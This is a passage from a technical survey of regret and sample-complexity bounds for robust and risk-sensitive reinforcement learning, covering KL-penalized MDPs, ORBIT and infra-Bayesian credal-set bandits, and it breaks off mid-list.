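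This adversary is milder than the one in earlier sections. Suppose an action leads with equal weight to two components, one that always gives a state worth 1 and another that always gives a state worth 0. With λ = 0.5, this step is worth 0.283 under the original penalty. It is worth 0.5 under Tang and colleagues' penalty, because each component has only one possible outcome and nature can't change it. With one component per state-action pair, the two models are the same.

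For the KL penalty, their algorithm regresses exp(−V(s′)/λ) on the weights and takes the logarithm afterwards, as in fitted-Z iteration. It then subtracts a further amount from each Q value, which is larger where there is less data. This pessimism is separate from the caution set by λ, because it protects against the agent's ignorance of p and shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas λ stays the same.

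Because of the pessimism, the log needs to cover only the pairs that the best robust policy visits, instead of those that any policy might visit. It must still cover them under every kernel in a robustly admissible set, where each component is within KL distance (max V)/λ of its nominal version. This bound is the finite-horizon counterpart of the radius β/(1−γ) that Theorem 5 requires.

The error is at most a coverage term times a factor that depends on the penalty. For H = 10 and λ = 1, leaving out the square-root terms, the factor is about 320d for total variation, 1,360d for χ² and 705,000d for KL, whose factor contains e^(H/λ). All three penalized hypotheses are non-crisp, so an agent can learn some non-crisp hypotheses from a log with enough coverage, with an error bound polynomial in the horizon.

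Tang and colleagues also proved that, for each of the three penalties, every algorithm has a worst-case error at least on the order of the coverage term. Their lower bound doesn't contain e^(H/λ), so it leaves open how much of that factor the linear model requires.

Earlier offline bounds for KL balls in this linear setting were also exponential. They assume a lower limit on the best λ in the ball's dual formula, and their exponent is H divided by that limit. An agent using a KL ball doesn't choose this λ and has no practical way to check whether the assumed limit holds. With a penalty, the agent sets λ and knows the exponent before it sees any data.

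In a five-state test with 100 logged samples, the non-robust version of the algorithm did better than the robust one when the test environment was close to the nominal one, but worse after a large change. On a simulated stock-option problem with 20 steps, the robust version took about as long to run as the non-robust one and less time than algorithms for KL and total-variation balls, which have to search for the best dual variable at each step.

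## Learning by acting in the nominal environment

An agent with neither a simulator nor a log has to gather its own data. It plays K episodes of H steps in an environment that follows p, and it observes only the transitions on its own path. Rewards within an episode aren't discounted. Its penalized-value regret, in symbols, is

Regret(K) = Σ ( V*(s_k) − V^{π_k}(s_k) ), summed over the episodes k = 1, …, K,

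where s_k is the state in which episode k starts, π_k is the policy that the agent plays in it, and V* is the best penalized value.

Researchers in robust MDPs and in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning have both proved bounds on this sum, but they define V^π differently. In robust MDPs it is the result of the game against nature, while in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning it is −(1/β) log E_p[exp(−βR)], where R is the total reward of the episode, usually without an adversary. Without discounting, the chain rule for KL divergence makes the two definitions equal for every deterministic policy. The algorithms in both literatures play only deterministic policies, so a regret bound from either one also holds for the other. The risk-sensitive papers also cover risk-seeking agents and use β < 0 for cautious ones, whereas here β is positive for a cautious agent.

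### From exp(βH²) to exp(βH)

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for this objective. Their value-iteration algorithm does the following in every episode, working backwards from the last step to get the value estimates V̂:

1. For every state-action pair it has tried, it averages exp(−β(r + V̂(s′))) over the recorded next states s′.
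2. It subtracts a bonus from this average. The bonus shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits.
3. It applies −(1/β) log to get an estimate of Q, and caps the estimate at the largest reward still available.
4. It plays the action with the highest estimate in every state and adds the new transitions to its record.

Subtracting the bonus raises the estimate of Q, so the agent overrates actions it has rarely tried. If it takes an overrated action and the result is bad, it still learns something about that action. Offline learning uses pessimism instead, because the agent can't try actions to check its estimates. An agent that learns by acting is therefore optimistic about what it doesn't know, while remaining cautious about nature.

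The regret of this algorithm is at most of order

(e^{3βH²} − 1)/(βH²) · √(H⁴S²AK),

up to logarithms. It grows like √K, but the exponent is quadratic in the horizon. With H = 10 and β = 0.1, a mild setting, the first factor is about 10¹², although the regret can never exceed KH = 10K. Fei and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least order (e^{βH/2} − 1)/β · √(T log T) in some problem, where T = KH. Some exponential growth is therefore unavoidable, but the two exponents were far apart.

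A year later, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found where the H² came from. The older proof tracks the difference between the agent's estimate V̂ and the true penalized value of the policy it plays. At every step this difference passes through an exponential, an average and a logarithm. As in the simulator bounds, the logarithm can magnify an error by up to e^{βH}, and H steps of this give e^{βH²}. (The contraction argument for planning avoids this factor by using the largest error over all states. An exploring agent can't use it, because it controls errors only on average over the states it visits.)

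The remedy is to take the exponential of both sides of the Bellman equation:

exp(−βQ(s, a)) = exp(−βr(s, a)) · E_p[exp(−βV(s′))].

This exponential Bellman equation is linear in exp(−βV), which is also why fitted-Z iteration works on logged data. An error in exp(−βV) at one step passes to the step before it multiplied by exp(−βr), which is at most 1. The proof then needs the logarithm only once, at the start of the episode, where it multiplies the error by at most e^{βH}/β. The new bound is of order

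(e^{βH} − 1)/(βH) · √(H⁴S²AK).

Fei and colleagues also made the bonus shrink towards the end of the episode, when less reward is at stake. This changes little for a cautious agent. With β = 1 and H = 10, the change reduces the bonus multiplier at the last step from almost 1 to 0.63. For a risk-seeking agent, which gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, the multiplier falls from about 22,000 to 1.7, and the old bonus would have left a factor of e^{2βH} in the regret.

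According to *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026), Xiaoyan Hu and Ho-Fung Leung adapted a method for ordinary MDPs to the exponential objective in 2023. They obtained a bound of (e^{βH} − 1)/β · √(H²SAK), which is smaller than the 2021 bound by a factor of √S. They also gave a problem-dependent bound that matches the lower bound on one class of MDPs, up to logarithmic factors.

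### Matching bounds

Essakine and Vernade mainly study a different task. The agent explores for as many episodes as it needs, then stops and returns a policy that must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. The known regret bounds implied a solution with a factor of e^{2βH}, because converting regret into a number of episodes squares the exponential. Essakine and Vernade reduced this to about e^{βH} and proved a lower bound that matches. For small ε, and up to constants and logarithms, both bounds on the number of episodes are

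S·A·H · (e^{βG/2} − e^{−βG/2})² / (β²ε²),

where G is the largest total reward that any policy could collect in one episode with the best possible luck. Since no reward exceeds 1, G is at most H. As β goes to zero the expression becomes S·A·H·G²/ε², which is the known optimal rate for ordinary MDPs when G is of order H.

As in the simulator proof of Bahrami and colleagues, the improvement comes from using the variance instead of the range. Because the exponential Bellman equation is linear, the variance of exp(−βR) over an episode splits into one contribution from each transition. The quantity that sets the speed of learning is then

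Var(exp(−βR)) / E_p[exp(−βR)]²,

which is at most of order e^{βG}, while an argument based on the range would give e^{2βG}. This splitting fails with discounting, because the average on the right of the exponential Bellman equation is then raised to the power γ and the equation is no longer linear. Essakine and Vernade present their result as closing the exponential gap that Mortensen and Talebi left in the simulator setting, by treating 1/(1−γ) as H. It does so for episodes. For the discounted recursion, the proof of Bahrami and colleagues is the one that applies.

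The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of exp(−βV) and plays the optimistic policy. After each episode, it computes an upper bound on that policy's shortfall, measured in exp(−βV). It stops when this bound is small relative to exp(−βV), because V is proportional to the logarithm of exp(−βV), so a small relative error in exp(−βV) gives a small absolute error in V. The agent doesn't need to know G.

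Essakine and Vernade prove the lower bound using an environment in which the agent must explore to observe a rare event. The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. Its next actions take it through a tree to one of many leaves, and its action at the leaf leads to a good state with reward 1 per step or a bad state with none. The probability of reaching the bad state is about e^{−βH}, and it is slightly lower for a single combination of departure time, leaf and action. The agent has to try on the order of S·A·H combinations often enough to see the bad state, which it reaches about once in e^{βH} tries. The construction uses the same kind of rare transition as the simulator lower bound. The additional factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so each step has to be learned separately.

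Using G instead of H matters when rewards are sparse. If an episode of 25 steps gives a single reward of 1 at the end, and β = 1, then e^{βH} is about 72 billion, but the squared difference in the formula is only 1.09, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral agent. The upper bound still depends on the horizon through a squared logarithm that contains e^{βH}, which adds a factor of up to (βH)². The constants are also enormous, with the one in the formal upper bound above 10²⁵, so the bounds match in how they scale but not in the number of episodes they imply.

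If the agent never stops, the same analysis gives a regret of order

(e^{βG/2} − e^{−βG/2})/β · √(SAHK) + (e^{βH}/β) · S²AH,

with a matching lower bound for the first term. Essakine and Vernade write out the proof for risk-seeking agents and say that it carries over to cautious ones. The first term dominates only after about e^{βH}·S³AH episodes. With β = 1, H = 10, five states and two actions, that is about 55 million.

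This table shows the regret bounds over the six years, with G = H and without constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. The last two columns give each bound divided by its limit as β goes to zero, for H = 10.

| Source | Regret | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | (e^{3βH²} − 1)/(βH²) · √(H⁴S²AK) | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 6.5 × 10¹²⁷ |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | (e^{βH} − 1)/(βH) · √(H⁴S²AK) | 1.7 | 2,200 |
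| Hu and Leung, 2023 | (e^{βH} − 1)/(βH) · √(H⁴SAK) | 1.7 | 2,200 |
| Essakine and Vernade, 2026 | (e^{βH/2} − e^{−βH/2})/β · √(HSAK) | 1.04 | 15 |

### The same problem from the robust side

He and colleagues came to the problem from robust MDPs. Their algorithm, Online Robust Bellman Iteration (ORBIT), covers balls and penalties based on KL, total variation and χ². For the KL penalty it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its counts and works backwards through the episode, computing

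Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ log E_p̂[exp(−V̂(s′)/λ)] + bonus,

capped at the largest reward still available. It then plays the best action in each state.

This is almost the algorithm of Fei and colleagues. The difference is that ORBIT adds its bonus after taking the logarithm, so the bonus has to cover the steepest part of the logarithm at every state-action pair. With n visits it is

(1 + λe^{βH}√S) · √(2 log(2SAHK/δ)/n).

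For β = 1, H = 10 and five states, the first factor is about 49,000, so the estimate for a first-step action stays at its maximum of 10 until the agent has tried that action at least 24 million times. A bonus inside the logarithm has a large effect only where the average of exp(−βV) is small.

In a robust problem, states that are common in the worst case may be rare in the agent's experience, which makes exploration harder. He and colleagues measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio, C. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability that π is in state s at step h when transitions follow p, and let q(s) be the same probability when nature plays its best reply to π. C is the largest value of q(s)/d(s) over all policies, steps and states. If C is 1,000, then for some policy and step, some state is 1,000 times as likely under nature's best reply as under p. For an ordinary MDP,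 C = 1.

For the KL penalty, the regret of ORBIT is at most of order

(1 + λe^{βH}√S) · ( C·SAH + H√(C·SAK) ).

For the total-variation and χ² penalties, the corresponding bounds have no exponential factor outside C. He et al. also proved that, for each penalty, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(CK) in some problem. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on how regret grows with C and K.

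The upper bound also contains a factor λe^{βH}, which the lower bound lacks. This factor is smallest at λ = H, where it equals about 2.7H, and it goes to infinity as λ grows, even though the problem then approaches an ordinary MDP. He et al. present their theorem as the first bound of this kind for penalized robust MDPs learned by acting. That may be right for total variation and χ², but for the KL penalty, the equivalence of the two definitions means that Fei et al. already had a regret bound growing like √K in 2020.

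### How far the KL penalty lets nature shift the visits

He et al. assume that C is polynomial in the horizon and in the numbers of states and actions. Under a KL penalty, C always has a finite upper bound. The following derivation, which isn't taken from any of these papers, starts from He et al.'s definition of nature's reply and arrives at a trajectory distribution that Essakine and Vernade use to analyse their algorithm.

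Fix a deterministic policy and write V_h for its penalized value from step h onwards. He and colleagues define the worst-case kernel as the minimizer in the policy's own Bellman equation. Under the KL penalty this is the familiar reply, which multiplies p(s′|s, a) by

exp(−βV_{h+1}(s′)) / E_p[exp(−βV_{h+1})].

By the Bellman equation, the average in the denominator equals exp(−β(V_h(s) − r_h)), where r_h is the reward at step h. So nature multiplies the probability of the transition from s_h to s_{h+1} by

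exp( β( V_h(s_h) − r_h − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) ) ).

Now multiply these factors along a whole trajectory τ. Each V_{h+1} cancels against the same term at the next step, and the value after the last step is zero. With P for the nominal distribution over trajectories and Q for nature's, only the first value and the rewards remain:

Q(τ)/P(τ) = exp( βV_1 − βR(τ) ).

We can check this with two plays of the 0.9 gamble at λ = 0.5, which have value V_1 = 1.506. Losing both plays gives R = 0, so nature multiplies the probability of that outcome by e^{2 × 1.506} ≈ 20.3, raising it from 1% to 20.3%. This matches the single-play result, where nature raises the probability of losing to 0.451, because 0.451² ≈ 20.3%.

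The definition of C concerns states, not whole trajectories. The ratio for a state s at step h is the average of Q(τ)/P(τ) over the nominal trajectories that pass through s at that step, so it can't exceed the largest value of Q(τ)/P(τ). Since R is never negative and V_1 is at most G,

C ≤ e^{βG} ≤ e^{βH}.

Stopping the product at step h gives a sharper bound. A state s is at most exp(β(V_1 − V_h(s))) times as common at that step in the worst case as under p, so nature can make a state much more common only if its value is much lower than the value at the start.

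This bound is for deterministic policies. He and colleagues' definition also covers randomized policies, for which the ratio can be larger. In their analysis of ball models, they note that their regret bounds need only the deterministic policies, since ORBIT plays only those.

The cap accounts for the factor that Fei and colleagues removed in 2021. At any one step, nature may multiply the probability of a transition by up to about e^{βH}. The older proof in effect allowed a factor this large at all H steps, for a total of e^{βH²}. But the factors along a trajectory cancel, and their product never exceeds e^{βH}. Once nature has sent the agent to a bad state, there is little value left to destroy, so nature changes later transition probabilities less.

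The cap is also nearly attained in Essakine and Vernade's construction, where failure has probability about e^{−βH} and nature raises it to about one half. He and colleagues' lower bound of √(CK) can therefore grow as fast as e^{βH/2}√K but no faster. The same e^{βH/2} is the exponential factor in Essakine and Vernade's regret bounds. The rare transitions that produce the exponential factor in the risk-sensitive papers lead to the states that He and colleagues' agent seldom sees.

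For a finite MDP with a KL penalty, learning by acting needs no assumption about the visitation ratio. With β = 1/H, no state is visited more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often in the worst case as under p. If β is fixed, C can grow exponentially with the horizon, so He and colleagues' assumption that it is polynomial can fail. Substituting the cap on C into their theorem gives a regret bound of order e^{3βH/2}√K, larger than Essakine and Vernade's bound by a factor of about e^{βH}.

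### Balls, and results without the ratio

A KL ball has no such cap. With a radius of 0.1, nature can raise a probability of one in a million to about 0.012, a ratio of nearly 12,000, and this ratio grows without limit as the transition becomes rarer. With a KL penalty instead, the ratio is at most e⁵ ≈ 148 when β = 1 and the two outcomes differ in value by 5.

He et al. turned this into a hardness result, which they state only for balls. For KL, χ² and total variation, they constructed problems in which one critical state is exponentially rare under p but common in the worst case. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2^{2A}, where A is the number of actions, and every algorithm's regret is at least of order 2^A·√K. With a KL penalty, the cap rules out this ratio unless βH is at least 1.39A, so adding actions while β and the horizon stay fixed can't produce it. The total-variation penalty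 also gives a non-crisp hypothesis, but it doesn't cap the ratio. Nature can send the agent to a state that p never reaches, which makes C infinite.

ORBIT also has a bound for KL balls. It requires a bounded C and a known lower limit on the positive transition probabilities, and the bound grows as that limit shrinks. The penalized version doesn't need the limit.

Later work on balls does without the ratio. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, gave an algorithm for KL balls that finds a policy within ε of the best from about

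H⁵ · e^{2H²} · S·A / (P_min · ε²)

samples, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters under p. Their lower bound is the same expression without e^{2H²}. They describe the bounds as matching up to the dependence on H, but with H = 10 that dependence is a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The proof also assumes a positive lower limit on the best dual variable for the ball. And the difficulty that C measures hasn't gone away, because 1/P_min is enormous whenever a single very rare transition leads to a critical state. For χ² balls their upper and lower bounds do match, up to logarithms, and neither contains an exponential.

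Ghosh, Atia and Wang then studied problems with very large state spaces. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) replaces the visitation ratio with a robust version of the Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often an agent can find its value function to be wrong in a way that its earlier errors didn't reveal. The paper reports regret bounds that grow more slowly than the number of episodes and don't depend on the numbers of states and actions. These results are for balls, and nature may use only transitions that are possible under p. Whether they extend to a KL penalty is an open question, though the penalty seems easier to handle because it has an explicit formula.

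### What ORBIT did in practice

He et al. tested the effect of C in a small problem with a total-variation ball of radius 1/3. The start state leads to a state x with probability b, and otherwise to a state that pays ½ for certain. Only one of the ten actions in x gives the best chance of a reward. In the worst case, the agent reaches x with probability b + 1/3, and C = 3 + 1/b. With b = 0.01, the agent would reach x about ten times in 1,000 episodes, enough to try each action once, but in the worst case it reaches x in 34% of episodes. After 1,000 episodes, the learned policies fell further short of the best one as C increased.

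A second test used five states, three steps and a family of changed environments that move a share of the probability at the first step from a state with reward 1 to a state with no reward. Policies trained with balls and with penalties performed about equally well. The ordinary policy lost reward quickly as the share grew, and every robust policy beat it once the share exceeded 0.6. He and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty. If the agent takes the first of its five actions at the start, moving a share of 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.37, which lowers the guaranteed reward by only 0.037.

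The third test was Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. In training, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. In the test environments, it also moves in the opposite direction with a probability of up to 0.3. Episodes last 25 steps and give a reward of 1 only if the agent is at the goal at the end, so G = 1. After 1,000 episodes, the robust policies did better than the ordinary one in most cases.

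These runs barely test the regret theorem. With λ = 0.1 and H = 25, the bonus in the theorem has a multiplier above 10¹⁰⁷, which would have kept every estimate at its cap for the whole experiment. He and colleagues instead used a tuned constant divided by √K, with the constant set to 0.001 for the KL penalty. The low value of G may help explain why so little exploration was enough, since it reduces the cap on C from e^{250} to e^{10}, about 22,000.

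The tests on Frozen Lake also go beyond what a KL penalty protects against. In most positions, p gives a move in the opposite direction probability zero, so the KL divergence of the test environment from p is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. The policy trained with the KL penalty may still have done better in these tests because it learned to keep away from the holes, which also helps against slips that have probability zero under p.

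## Learning when the environment need not follow any single model: regret bounds for credal sets

Every algorithm so far estimates a single nominal kernel from samples drawn from it. Infra-Bayesian learning theory doesn't assume that such a kernel exists. The agent learns from the same environment that gives it rewards, and nature may change the probabilities from round to round, as long as they stay within the limits of some hypothesis in the agent's class.

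### Learnability for partial hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows a set of environments. It gives each policy a credal set of distributions over infinite histories, and the policy's value is its expected discounted reward under the worst of them. A policy's regret is the highest value that any policy attains minus its own value. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a single family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret per step goes to zero for every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. The family can't depend on the hypothesis because the agent doesn't know which one is true.

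Some classes aren't learnable even when each hypothesis allows only one environment. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard example. In one environment, a certain first move leads to permanent happiness and every other first move to permanent misery, and in the other environment these outcomes are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, it has maximal regret in one of the two, and nothing it learns afterwards helps. Learning theorists call such irreversible choices traps.

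The simplest way to exclude traps is to study bandits, in which the agent picks an action (an "arm") in each round and no choice affects what is available later. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, proved the first regret bounds for bandits with credal sets. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has a fixed credal set of outcome distributions. The agent doesn't know these sets, only a class of hypotheses about which arm has which set. In each round the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary chooses the outcome distribution from that arm's set.

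### Maximin regret

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended this to a general theory. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) of outcome distributions to each action a. An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, its outcome distribution for each action a lies in M(a). The distribution may therefore depend on the full history. An environment can be consistent with more than one hypothesis.

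The reward is a known function of the action and the outcome, with values between 0 and 1. Write V_M for the best worst-case reward under M, which is the largest value over actions a of the lowest expected reward in M(a). The maximin regret over T rounds is

Regret(M) = max over environments consistent with M of { T·V_M − E[total reward] }.

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on T, has regret of order T^p with p < 1 for every hypothesis in the class. This is slightly stricter than requiring average regret to vanish. For example, if regret is T/log T, the average goes to zero, but regret grows faster than T^p for every p < 1.

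Suppose a bandit has two arms that pay 1 or 0, and there are two hypotheses. Under the first, arm 1 pays with probability at least 0.6 in every round and arm 2 may do anything. Under the second, arm 2 pays with probability at least 0.4 and arm 1 may do anything. Let the agent play arm 1 until its total reward is 200 less than 0.6 per round, and then play arm 2 for good. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most a little over 200 for either hypothesis:

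- If the first hypothesis is true, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of ever switching at about 0.03%.
- If the second is true, the agent earned at least 0.6 per round minus about 200 before any switch, and it expects at least 0.4 per round afterwards.

If both hypotheses are true, the regret bound for the first applies, so the agent earns about 0.6 per round. In general, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis.

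The agent doesn't have to find out which hypothesis is true, because a false hypothesis does no harm while the agent is earning as much as that hypothesis predicts. For example, if arm 1 pays with probability 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and 0.4 after that, the first hypothesis is false. The agent never switches, but it still earns about 6,500, more than the 4,000 that the second hypothesis guarantees.

The learner has a harder task in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), where it must predict sets of labels instead of earning rewards. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and includes nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a hypothesis might use physics to limit a car's next position but leave the driver's choice within those limits open. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, of order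 √N or of order N, depending on the hypothesis class. Even this learner may never discover the whole set of allowed labels, because the adversary can avoid some of them forever.

### Measuring what a choice can teach

For ordinary hypotheses, where each action has a single outcome distribution, Dylan Foster and colleagues had measured the difficulty of a hypothesis class by its decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). The DEC is the regret the agent might suffer if the truth is a hypothesis that its observations can hardly distinguish from its current belief about each action. If the DEC is small, the agent learns something whenever it loses a lot of reward.

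Appel and Kosoy measure distinguishability by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √( μ(x)·ν(x) ),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance from a belief to a credal set is the distance to the set's nearest member. If the belief already lies in the set, the distance is zero, because nature could behave exactly as the agent expects without violating the hypothesis.

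Their version, the fuzzy DEC, is defined for a class ℋ, a belief M̄ and a tolerance ε:

dec_ε(ℋ, M̄) = min over π of max over w of Σ w(M) · ( V_M − E[reward under M̄ when a follows π] ).

Here π is a probability distribution over actions, and w gives each hypothesis a nonnegative weight, with a total of at most 1. The weights must satisfy

Σ w(M) · E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²,

where the arrow stands for the distance from a distribution to the set. A hypothesis that is far from the belief can have only a small weight.

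In the two-armed example, suppose the agent believes that arm 1 pays with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. This belief fits the second hypothesis exactly, but its squared distance from the first on arm 1 is 0.00506. If the agent plays arm 1, it expects to earn 0.5 and would have a regret of 0.1 if the first hypothesis were true. With ε² = 0.001, that hypothesis can have a weight of at most 0.001/0.00506 ≈ 0.2, so the fuzzy DEC is about 0.02. Arm 2 would be worse, because the agent would have a regret of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and learn nothing about it.

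A strict cut-off at distance ε, as in the older theory, would drop the first hypothesis from the calculation. Appel and Kosoy adopted the weights because they couldn't prove a regret guarantee for hypotheses beyond the cut-off. The fuzzy DEC also equals the regret exchanged for information at the best exchange rate. In the example, that rate is about 20 units of regret per unit of squared distance, and 20 × 0.001 is again 0.02.

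Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, repeats four steps:

1. An estimator turns the history into a belief about every action.
2. The algorithm finds the distribution π that minimizes the fuzzy DEC for this belief and the hypotheses still in play.
3. It draws an action from π and observes the outcome.
4. It drops the hypotheses whose accumulated distance from the beliefs exceeds a fixed budget.

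Let Err be the budget, which bounds the accumulated squared distance between the beliefs and any true hypothesis. Let Opt bound the total amount by which the beliefs overstate the expected reward. If each bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, then for every hypothesis M in the class

Regret(M) ≤ 2T · dec_ε(ℋ) + Opt + 2Tδ, with ε² = Err/T,

where dec_ε(ℋ) is the fuzzy DEC for the worst possible belief.

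A small Err implies a small Opt when hypotheses are single-valued, but not when they are credal sets. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 on some arm, the environment gives 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is inside the set, so its distance from the set is zero in every round, although the agent overestimates its reward by 0.1 each time.

### An estimator built like a prediction market

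To keep both errors small, Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's belief. A bettor bets only if the odds are outside its hypothesis's set, and then it bets in favour of the set's nearest member. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

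With odds of 0.5 on arm 1, the bettor for the first hypothesis bets as if the probability were 0.6. Its wealth grows by 10% if the arm pays and shrinks by 10% if it doesn't, which is a fair bet at the market's odds. If the true probability is 0.6, the bettor gains 2% per round on average, but this can't continue indefinitely because its wealth would exceed the market's total. So either the odds move towards its hypothesis or the hypothesis is false.

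Another bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the market overstates the agent's reward. It can't profit forever either, and this limits Opt. (A third kind of bettor keeps the algorithm from dividing by zero.) For a finite class, the bounds are

Err ≤ log( 2|ℋ|/δ ) and Opt ≤ √T · ( 2√(log 2) + √(2 log(1/δ)) ).

The first is close to what Bayesian updating achieves for single-valued hypotheses. It doesn't depend on T, and it grows roughly logarithmically with the number of hypotheses.

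To handle an infinite class when there are finitely many outcomes, the algorithm picks a finite set of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within a small distance of one of them. It then enlarges each picked hypothesis to include all distributions within that distance of it. If a hypothesis in the class is true, so is the enlarged version of the picked hypothesis near it, and the market can therefore run on the enlarged hypotheses. This works only because hypotheses may be sets of distributions, since a single distribution that is almost right is still false.

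### How far the bounds characterize learnability

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, in terms of the same coefficient. The bounds don't match. This is what they give for three rates at which the fuzzy DEC might shrink with ε, if we leave out estimation errors and logarithms:

| Fuzzy DEC proportional to | Regret of the algorithm | Regret that no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
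| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The gap doesn't affect whether regret of order T^p with p < 1 is possible. No algorithm achieves it if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. Estimations to Decisions achieves it if the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and some estimator has Err and Opt that grow more slowly than T^q for some q < 1.

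Appel and Kosoy describe this as a full characterization of power-law learnability, but the condition on the estimator limits the result. The market satisfies the condition for all finite classes with finitely many outcomes, and for infinite classes that a moderate number of hypotheses can cover. If a class has a small DEC but no estimator that satisfies the condition, the theorems don't determine whether it is power-law learnable.

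The theory improved on the regret bound for linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis. In this setting, each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space, and nature may choose any outcome distribution that satisfies W linear equations. The earlier bound grows like Z²√(WT), and the new one grows like Z√(WT). Both bounds also contain two geometric factors. One acts like a condition number, and the other grows as the solution set of the equations comes closer to being parallel to a face of the set of all distributions.

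### Robust MDPs as a special case

Episodic robust MDPs fit the same framework if each episode counts as one round. The round's action is the policy for the whole episode, and its outcome is the trajectory. An episode has H steps, with S states and A actions. At every step, state and action, the hypothesis allows a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state, and nature picks from this set knowing the full trajectory so far. The agent restarts at the beginning of every episode, so a mistake can trap it in a bad state only until the episode ends.

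For T episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order

√( H²S³A·T ),

up to logarithms, on the class of all 1-bounded robust MDPs. A robust MDP is 1-bounded if nature has at least one permitted way to behave under which the expected reward still to come is never more than 1, whatever the state, the step and the agent's policy. This doesn't stop the agent from collecting more, because nature may be more generous. It does mean that no hypothesis guarantees the agent more than 1 per episode. Any robust MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 becomes 1-bounded when we divide the rewards by H, so without the assumption the bound has an extra factor of H.

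The best earlier bound, from research on learning in zero-sum games, grew like T^(2/3) and didn't assume 1-boundedness. After accounting for the factor of H and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is about 156,000 episodes for five states and two actions.

Research on zero-sum games also explains the choice of maximin regret. Work on adversarial reinforcement learning usually compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight. For some robust MDPs, every algorithm's regret against that benchmark is exponential in the horizon. Maximin regret compares the agent only with the value the hypothesis guarantees, and that result doesn't apply to it.

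The class of 1-bounded robust MDPs is too large for the estimator, because a credal set can have any convex shape and describing one may take infinitely many numbers. Appel and Kosoy's solution is to replace each hypothesis with a simpler one. Let V_h(s) be the worst-case value from state s at step h. By the robust Bellman equation, some action a* satisfies

E_μ[ r + V_{h+1}(s′) ] ≥ V_h(s) for every distribution μ that nature may choose after a*.

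The surrogate hypothesis keeps only this inequality. After a*, nature may choose any distribution that satisfies it, and after any other action nature may choose any distribution. Because the inequality is linear, the distributions that satisfy it form a half-space of the set of all distributions.

The surrogate allows everything the original allows, so it is true whenever the original is. It also has the same worst-case value, because an agent that always takes a* still gets at least V_1, and nature's extra options can't raise the guarantee. Low regret on the surrogate is therefore low regret on the original. The agent only has to learn which action to take and what value that action guarantees, not the shape of nature's set.

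To specify a surrogate, we need one action, S values and one constant for each state and step. With H = 10 and S = 5, that makes 300 numbers and 50 actions. A market-like estimator for this class has an Err of order HS², up to logarithms. The fuzzy DEC, with a modified measure of distance, is at most of order √(HSA)·ε. Since ε² = Err/T, the main term in the regret bound is

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = √(H²S³A·T).

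The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for zero-sum games, but it observes the opponent's action at each step. When the opponent is nature, that action is the choice of a distribution, and the agent sees only the outcome.

### Efficient algorithms and where they stop

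*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of linear bandits with credal sets. The arms x and the outcomes y each form a Euclidean ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking x and y, and nature may use any distribution whose mean outcome satisfies them. A further condition keeps the solution sets from being nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

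The agent's task is to learn the subspace that the equations define. It can't learn all of it if nature only ever uses part, but directions that nature never uses don't affect the reward. Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simple method:

1. Keep an ellipsoid of arm-outcome combinations that the data have shown to be feasible.
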